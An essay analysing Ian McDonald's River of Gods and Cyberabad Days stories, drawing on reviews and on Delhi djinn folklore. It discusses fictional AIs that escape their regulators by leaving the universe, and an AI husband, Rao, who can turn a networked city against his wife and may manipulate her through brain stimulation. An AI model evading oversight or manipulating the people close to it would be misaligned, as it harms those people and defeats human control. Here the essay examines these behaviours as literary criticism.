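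Reviewers disagree about the sphere's age. Green Man Review describes it as older than the Solar System (about 4.6 billion years), and Shenoy as older than the known universe (about 13.8 billion). Only Shenoy's version would require it to have come from outside this universe. In either case, it contains portraits of people who are alive in 2047, probably because its makers had already met them. Aeais that had left this universe would no longer be bound by its time and could have sent the sphere into our distant past. If so, the aeais Nandha is chasing had already escaped billions of years before anyone founded the Krishna Cops.

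According to Green Man Review, an infinity of universes suits some interpretations of Hindu theology. The review compares the new universe that each choice creates in quantum theory with the cycle of rebirth. The comparison is loose, because in rebirth one self passes through many lives in turn, while in the quantum version one life splits into many at once. Teppo's "salvation" also needs caution, because for most Hindu schools salvation means release from the whole cycle of birth and death. A soul reborn in a better world, even a heaven, has not reached it, and by that standard neither have the aeais that move to another universe.

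The stories converge in what Escape Pod's *Book Review* (2011) calls an "anime-style ball of white light". Its reviewer was slightly disappointed and felt that the twist sent many well-loved characters off in vague directions. *2004 BSFA* also found the ending shaky and blamed the genre, because novels about superhuman AI always move towards apotheosis, the moment when something becomes a god, and that is hard to portray well. It is harder still in McDonald's case because he tells the story through many characters with partial views, all of whom see the apotheosis only from outside.

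### Who wins

The aeais' departure gives the Krishna Cops roughly what the Hamilton Acts demand, since the aeais that leave are no longer in any country that bans them. It is hardly a victory for the Krishna Cops, though, because Nandha did not drive the aeais out by excommunicating them and no government set the terms. The aeais survive, as they wanted, but as refugees. The aeai accountants and wedding planners gain nothing and are as illegal as before.

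Older stories about artificial minds tend to end with either the humans or the machines defeated. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", has the robots exterminate almost all of humanity. In the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), an astronaut shuts down the murderous computer HAL. The aeais reminded one LibraryCat reader of William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984), which is closer to McDonald. It also has police for AIs, and the AI that defeats them is more interested in finding others of its kind than in ruling people. Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013), released nearly a decade after *River of Gods*, ends with AI companions leaving their human users for somewhere humans cannot follow.

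The aeais leave humanity instead of conquering it, which is kinder but not very flattering, because a conqueror at least wants something that the conquered have. The aeais are curious enough about human beings to create Aj and run a soap opera, but their curiosity does not make them stay.

### The people who stay behind

*Vishnu at the Cat Circus*, the novella that closes *Cyberabad Days*, spans the events of the novel and continues well beyond them. Its narrator, Vishnu, is one of the genetically engineered Brahmins. He has lost his former status and now runs a circus of trained cats, whose main trick is to run in a circle. The blog review *2010 Hugo nominee, novella* (2010) describes his bad luck. In his twenties he has political influence but still has an adolescent's body, and technology makes him obsolete before he finishes growing up.

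Vishnu's parents paid for the best child money could buy, but his older brother, who has no engineered advantages, creates the future. Readers on LibraryCat's *Cyberabad Days* page describe that future as one in which India's middle class pursues immortality by uploading their minds into computers. The publisher's description calls Vishnu's contemporaries "the final generation of humanity". McDonald writes in the novella that in India "the visible and the invisible mingled like two rivers", a line Dan Hartland quotes in Strange Horizons. Later in the story, people with enough money move permanently from the visible world to the invisible one.

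The uploaded middle class still depends on this universe, unlike the aeais, who escaped to one of their own. As one of the LibraryCat readers points out, every ecosystem has its limits. Water is scarce in the India of flesh and blood, and storage space, which immortal minds need in vast quantities, is scarce in the virtual one. The uploaded push the poor aside to get what they need, much as Awadh dammed the Ganges, depriving Bharat of water.

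*Vishnu at the Cat Circus*, a 2010 blog review named after the novella, takes the main theme to be that progress widens the gap between the haves and the have-nots, and that the poor may not be able to do much about it. Vishnu promises his audience a great confrontation with a villain, but it never comes. He has some hope of a partial solution, but the story ends before anyone can tell whether it works.

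## Djinns and a living goddess in the lives of ordinary people

*The Djinn's Wife* sorts the inhabitants of Delhi into djinns of fire, people of clay and aeais of word. "Word" suits software, since a program is a piece of writing that does things. The narrator calls the city's fifty million aeais a young and energetic race, "understanding little of their power". That description would fit a strong child, or a new husband who doesn't know how much he frightens his wife, but not a god like Vishnu.

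### Delhi's other invisible residents

The narrator also calls Delhi the "City of Djinns", the title of a 1993 travel book by the Scottish writer William Dalrymple. Dalrymple credits the idea to Pir Sadr-ud-Din, a Sufi (Muslim mystic) he met in the ruined citadel of Firoz Shah Kotla. The Pir described the djinns as a race "like us in all things". Invaders had burned Delhi many times, he said, but it always rose again because the djinns loved it too much to see it empty. He said they haunted every house and street corner, and anyone who concentrated might hear them whisper.

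McDonald had to change very little. His aeais are everywhere in Delhi too, and people hear them through a hook behind the ear. The Pir had to fast for forty-one days to try to see a djinn, but anyone with a palmer can talk to an aeai on the way to work.

These djinns have little in common with the genie in Aladdin's lamp. Tribune India's *Djinns Amongst Us* (2026) says that the djinns of the Quran do not grant wishes, and EBSCO's *Jinn (genie)* adds that they are mortal. Le Breton (2024), in *The Jinns We Live With*, retells a Delhi anthropologist's family story about a neighbour who sealed up a lamppost with cement. Djinns then banged on the neighbour's windows and bothered the children, until the family called in someone who could talk to djinns. This person said that a djinn had possessed the family's boy and that the cement had closed up the djinns' home.

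In *Jinnealogy*, Taneja compares the letters that people leave for the djinns at Firoz Shah Kotla to the petitions that any subject could in principle bring before a medieval sultan. The site became prominent after the Emergency of 1975–77, when Indira Gandhi's government suspended democracy. Many visitors come from poor districts of Old Delhi where the state had demolished homes and sterilised people by force, so they have little reason to expect help from officials.

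The photographer Taha Ahmad read some of the letters, and Atlas Obscura's *A Photographer's Journey Into New Delhi's House of Djinns* describes two of them. In one, a woman asked forgiveness for her husband, who had tried to kill her lover. The other contained passport photographs of a whole family with a missing child. Ahmad also overheard a self-appointed holy man offering to speed up a case in the "court of the djinns" for more money.

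Visitors are also wary of attracting the djinns. According to Vice's *Dungeons and Djinns*, they cover their hair because djinns like long hair and perfume, and one might fall in love with them. Muslim jurists argued for centuries about whether a human could lawfully marry a djinn, and most disapproved.

### Esha and A.J. Rao

Esha is a dancer who grew up in the Delhi slums. *The 2007 Hugo Award* (2007), a blog review of that year's nominees, describes her as brittle and angry because her position is precarious and she must constantly please people, as a dancer or as a possible bride. When A.J. Rao, the aeai diplomat and soap actor, begins to court her, she sees him as her way out.

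An elderly relative tells Esha that marrying Rao would be "like marrying a Muslim, or even a Christian", and that he is not a real person. Vector quotes this as an example of how the story fits new problems into old Indian customs. The relative has no rule for aeais, so she treats Rao as an extreme case of a familiar problem, the unsuitable husband. The djinns of Firoz Shah Kotla are more accepting, and Taneja found that women go to them about loves their families forbid, such as a Muslim woman's love for a Hindu man.

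Esha and Rao have the wedding of the season, and she becomes the first human to marry an aeai. He has no body, so he makes love to her by stimulating her brain, very successfully according to Gizmodo's *“Cyberabad Days” Blasts Into India's High Tech Future*. When they quarrel, he can turn the networked city against her. She discovers that by marrying him she has "opted out of humanity" (*The 2007 Hugo Award*), and life with him becomes unlivable.

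Politics then disrupts the marriage. Awadh signs the Hamilton Acts, partly to win American support for its dam, and this concession makes Rao, himself a diplomat, a rogue overnight.

McDonald reveals the narrator's identity only at the end, but the opening gives a hint. The narrator was born in Ladakh, in the far north, to a mother who was "Delhi born and raised", so a reader could reasonably guess that the narrator is Esha's child. Vector suggests that the romance sounds larger than life partly because this narrator is used to seeing life as a soap opera. If so, some of Rao's charm and menace may come from the way the narrator tells the story.

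### Why Rao is a djinn and not a god

Hindu gods also fall in love and lose their tempers, so jealousy does not make Rao a djinn. Djinns differ from gods in their standing. According to the Quran, God made both djinns and humans to worship him, so a djinn is a fellow creature with the same duties, and a Muslim who worshipped one would commit a grave sin. People can love a djinn, owe it an apology or have it thrown out of the house without thinking it wiser or better than they are.

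A djinn is therefore a better image than a god for most of the aeais in Delhi. They share a city with people, each side has something the other wants, and each can wrong the other. People can also settle a quarrel with a djinn, as the family with the lamppost did, but not with Brahman.

But bargaining works only if both sides have something to offer, and expelling a djinn requires outside help. The lamppost family could send for an expert. Esha would probably have to call for help over a network that Rao can reach, then travel through streets where aeais direct the traffic. Tangent Online reads the story as a study of human nature, in which the technology might as well be magic. That reading fits Rao's jealousy but not his power, since a jealous human husband can take his wife's phone but usually can't control the traffic lights. Some real abusers have since gained a little of that power.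 In 2018, The New York Times reported that abusers were using internet-connected locks, thermostats and cameras to frighten their partners.

It is also unclear how freely Esha chose Rao. She was poor and frightened of becoming poorer, and both of his professions had trained him to win people over. Vector leaves open how far the couple's romance has been stage-managed, because the mind behind *Town and Country* uses the show to study people. Esha may have married one of its characters while it was studying her. Once they are married, Rao can produce pleasure directly in the brain she uses to judge whether he is good for her. She would have no way to check whether he was taking advantage of this, even if he never did.

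*The 2007 Hugo Award* compares the plot to *Bluebeard*, the French tale of a woman who marries a rich stranger and finds the bodies of his former wives in a locked room. The reviewer reads both women as being punished for choosing a husband outside the conventions of their society. In Charles Perrault's version, Bluebeard's wife survives because her brothers arrive and kill him. The Hamilton Acts play the brothers' role in McDonald's story, but they were not passed for Esha's sake and would have outlawed Rao even if he had been kind.

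### What makes a girl a goddess

The narrator of *The Little Goddess* is even closer to her aeais than Esha is to Rao, and ends up wanting to keep them. Her story begins when she is three, as her uncle pushes her across a ravine in a goat cage hung from a cable. He has what seems to be a stroke. She thinks he is playing and bounces the cage, and he falls into the river and drowns. Her parents find her smiling and conclude that she is destined to be a goddess.

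At about five she passes the Kumari's test by sitting calmly among severed buffalo heads while the other girls scream. McDonald bases the test on popular legend. Rashmila Shakya, a former royal Kumari, wrote in her memoir *From Goddess to Mortal* (2005) that no masked men try to frighten the candidates.

The narrator is twelve when the attendant who thinks the girl's palmer is unclean stamps on the earpiece. The girl dives to save it, and the woman's heel crushes her fingertip. She watches the blood as if the pain belonged to someone else. By dawn she is in a car going home, trying to work out how it feels to be human. It feels so much like being a goddess that she begins to suspect "you are divine because people say you are".

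She has good grounds for this. When the crowds ask her for rain, she searches for it through the eye of a weather aeai in orbit and finds it coming across the sea. Three days later it rains in Kathmandu, and people beat tin cups in the streets and praise her. She learns only later that climate change is causing the strange weather. When protests break out, the police and the demonstrators both claim her. Her worshippers exalt her and the king bows to her, but she can rarely leave her palace and has almost no say in how she uses her position.

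People in her village still don't treat the former goddess as an ordinary girl. They cross the street to avoid her, and when accidents happen they start talking about her uncle again. A man who buys brides for the Indian market tells her father that people may pretend not to believe in the curse of the Kumari, but they act as if they do. At fourteen she goes with the buyer to Delhi, where an agency parades her before rich bachelors. Fantasy Literature's *Cyberabad Days by Ian McDonald* calls her a novelty by this stage, and her only serious suitor treats her as one. He is a genetically engineered Brahmin, a twenty-year-old with the body of a ten-year-old, who walks around her as if she were in a museum and agrees to the price. She runs away on their wedding night.

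The narrator does not fully believe her own theory. The other girls at the agency ask her for small blessings, and she stops giving them because she fears her power is passing to the girls and winning them the good husbands.

The theory also fits a Kumari better than an aeai. If Nepal stopped believing in its goddess, she would be a child in a red dress, but aeais would still run Delhi's water and power even if the city stopped being impressed by them. An aeai's power comes from an earlier, more mundane decision to let aeais do the work, and does not depend on whether people call it a god.

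### Five minds in one skull

The runaway bride begs Ashok, the dataraja she once met at a bride parade, to make her well and turn her into one person instead of two. He replies that there are no disorders, only "adaptive behaviors", and asks whether she would cure a singer of his talent. She had needed to split herself in two to stay sane as a goddess.

Ashok may be right about that. The detachment that let her smile in the cage also got her through the night of the buffalo heads. But he has a use for her as she is, because the ban is approaching and he needs a smuggler who can endure another mind in her head. On a converted gas carrier off Kerala, outside territorial waters, two men open her skull and send in tiny robots to build processors out of protein. Gizmodo calls her "the perfect cognitive mule".

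The narrator first carries an astrology program, which takes her out into the garden. There the planets become characters with loves and hatreds, and she can read every human life in them. By morning, she cannot tell where the program stops and she begins. On the train to Varanasi, a businesswoman looks down on her as a simpering little wife, and the narrator thinks the woman would be slower to judge if she knew what the narrator and the program really were. Ashok's agent then removes the program, and the narrator feels that she has been holy again and is now "just meat".

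This fits poorly with her theory of divinity. Nobody on the train was worshipping her, and the program was, by Ashok's account, not very smart. She felt like a goddess anyway, because she could see more than other people. Perhaps people confer the title of goddess, but the feeling can have another source.

On her last trip she carries five aeais at once. She asks Ashok three times whether it is safe, and he only swallows and nods. When she wakes up, the narration changes from "I" to "we". As the Kumari she had always called herself "we" by royal convention, but now the word is accurate, because she sees everything in five ways. When she finds Ashok asleep among his machines, the medical aeai notes his low blood sugar and the chip designer identifies the storage equipment.

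She also says that she is "legion", the name that a crowd of demons tells Jesus in the Gospel of Mark, before he drives them out of a man and into a herd of pigs. EBSCO notes that people in the Islamic world often blame djinns for mental illness, and a traditional healer would try to send them away. The narrator has had enough of minds being taken out of her and wants these ones to stay.

### Gods, demons and who gets to decide

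The narrator calls her passengers "gods" and "demons" almost interchangeably. While recovering from surgery, she reflects that demons are "merely the mirrors of the gods", because the winners write history. She thinks the universe would look no different if the demon king Ravana had won his war.

Hindu tradition partly supports her view. In many texts, the gods and the demons have the same father. They churn the ocean together to get the nectar of immortality, and the gods then trick the demons out of their share. Ravana is a scholar and a devotee of Shiva. But in the *Ramayana*, he also abducts another man's wife, Sita, and which side won might have mattered to Sita.

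The five aeais have mythological names that suit their work. Nasatya, one of the physicians of the gods, is the medical program, and Vaishvanara, the fire that digests food, is the nutritionist. Brihaspati, the teacher of the gods, designs chips, and Tvastri, the divine craftsman, repairs machines. The architect is Maya, who built for the demons. At Varanasi station, where the Krishna Cops are scanning every passenger, the narrator prays to her gods and Maya answers. It remembers drawing the station's plans and shows her a drain under the platform. The narrator, who once walked to her palace on white silk, escapes by crawling through sewage with a demon as her guide.

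Throughout the story, people's fears are a poor guide to what is dangerous. The masked dancers at the narrator's test are afraid of her, though she is only five. The Australian girl who looks after her following the operation leaves small stolen presents outside her door, but is too afraid of what the aeais might turn her into to come in. The things that harm the narrator, including a bride buyer, a husband and police robots, are mostly ordinary, and few people in the story find them uncanny.

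### Accepting the machines

Vector argues that each woman's fate depends on how far she is willing to integrate with the aeais around her, and so to accept the future. On this reading, resistance to change helps doom Esha's marriage, while the narrator of *The Little Goddess* survives because she treats her condition as an adaptation. The endings fit this reading, since Esha's story ends with the couple driven apart and *The Little Goddess* ends with six minds on a mountain road.

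But it is odd to measure either woman's willingness. Esha's husband could turn a city against her, so it seems harsh to call her objection a resistance to change. The narrator agreed to carry aeais before she knew what it involved, when she had no money and could not go home. The bride buyer had told her stories of former Kumaris in that position who ended up in brothels. She later describes Ashok as a saviour who "had always only wanted me for my sickness". Vector allows for some of this, concluding that the stories give people free will but not free choice.

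Control over the aeais explains the two outcomes at least as well. Rao exists outside Esha, throughout the city, and can act against her without her help. The five aeais can act only through the narrator's body, and they lose their home if the police open her skull. While Ashok employs her, he decides which minds she carries and when she loses them. She can keep the last five only because the police arrest him and a robot kills the agent who was supposed to remove them. She then empties his bank account and catches a bus.

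Her independence from the aeais is less certain. On the road to Kathmandu, the medical program gives her a tone of command that makes a mother hand over a sick baby. When the engine fails, the narrator says that the demon, not she, rushed to the driver. Afterwards the demon "returned to his place", which suggests that somebody is still in charge. She decides to settle in the mountains, where she will heal people and mend machines, and she calls this a little divinity. It will still depend on what people say about her, since they must first stop being afraid and come to her door, but this time she will have done something useful for them first. She also hopes for a man who is not afraid of her, but she does not expect to be lonely without one, because she will have "a houseful of demons".
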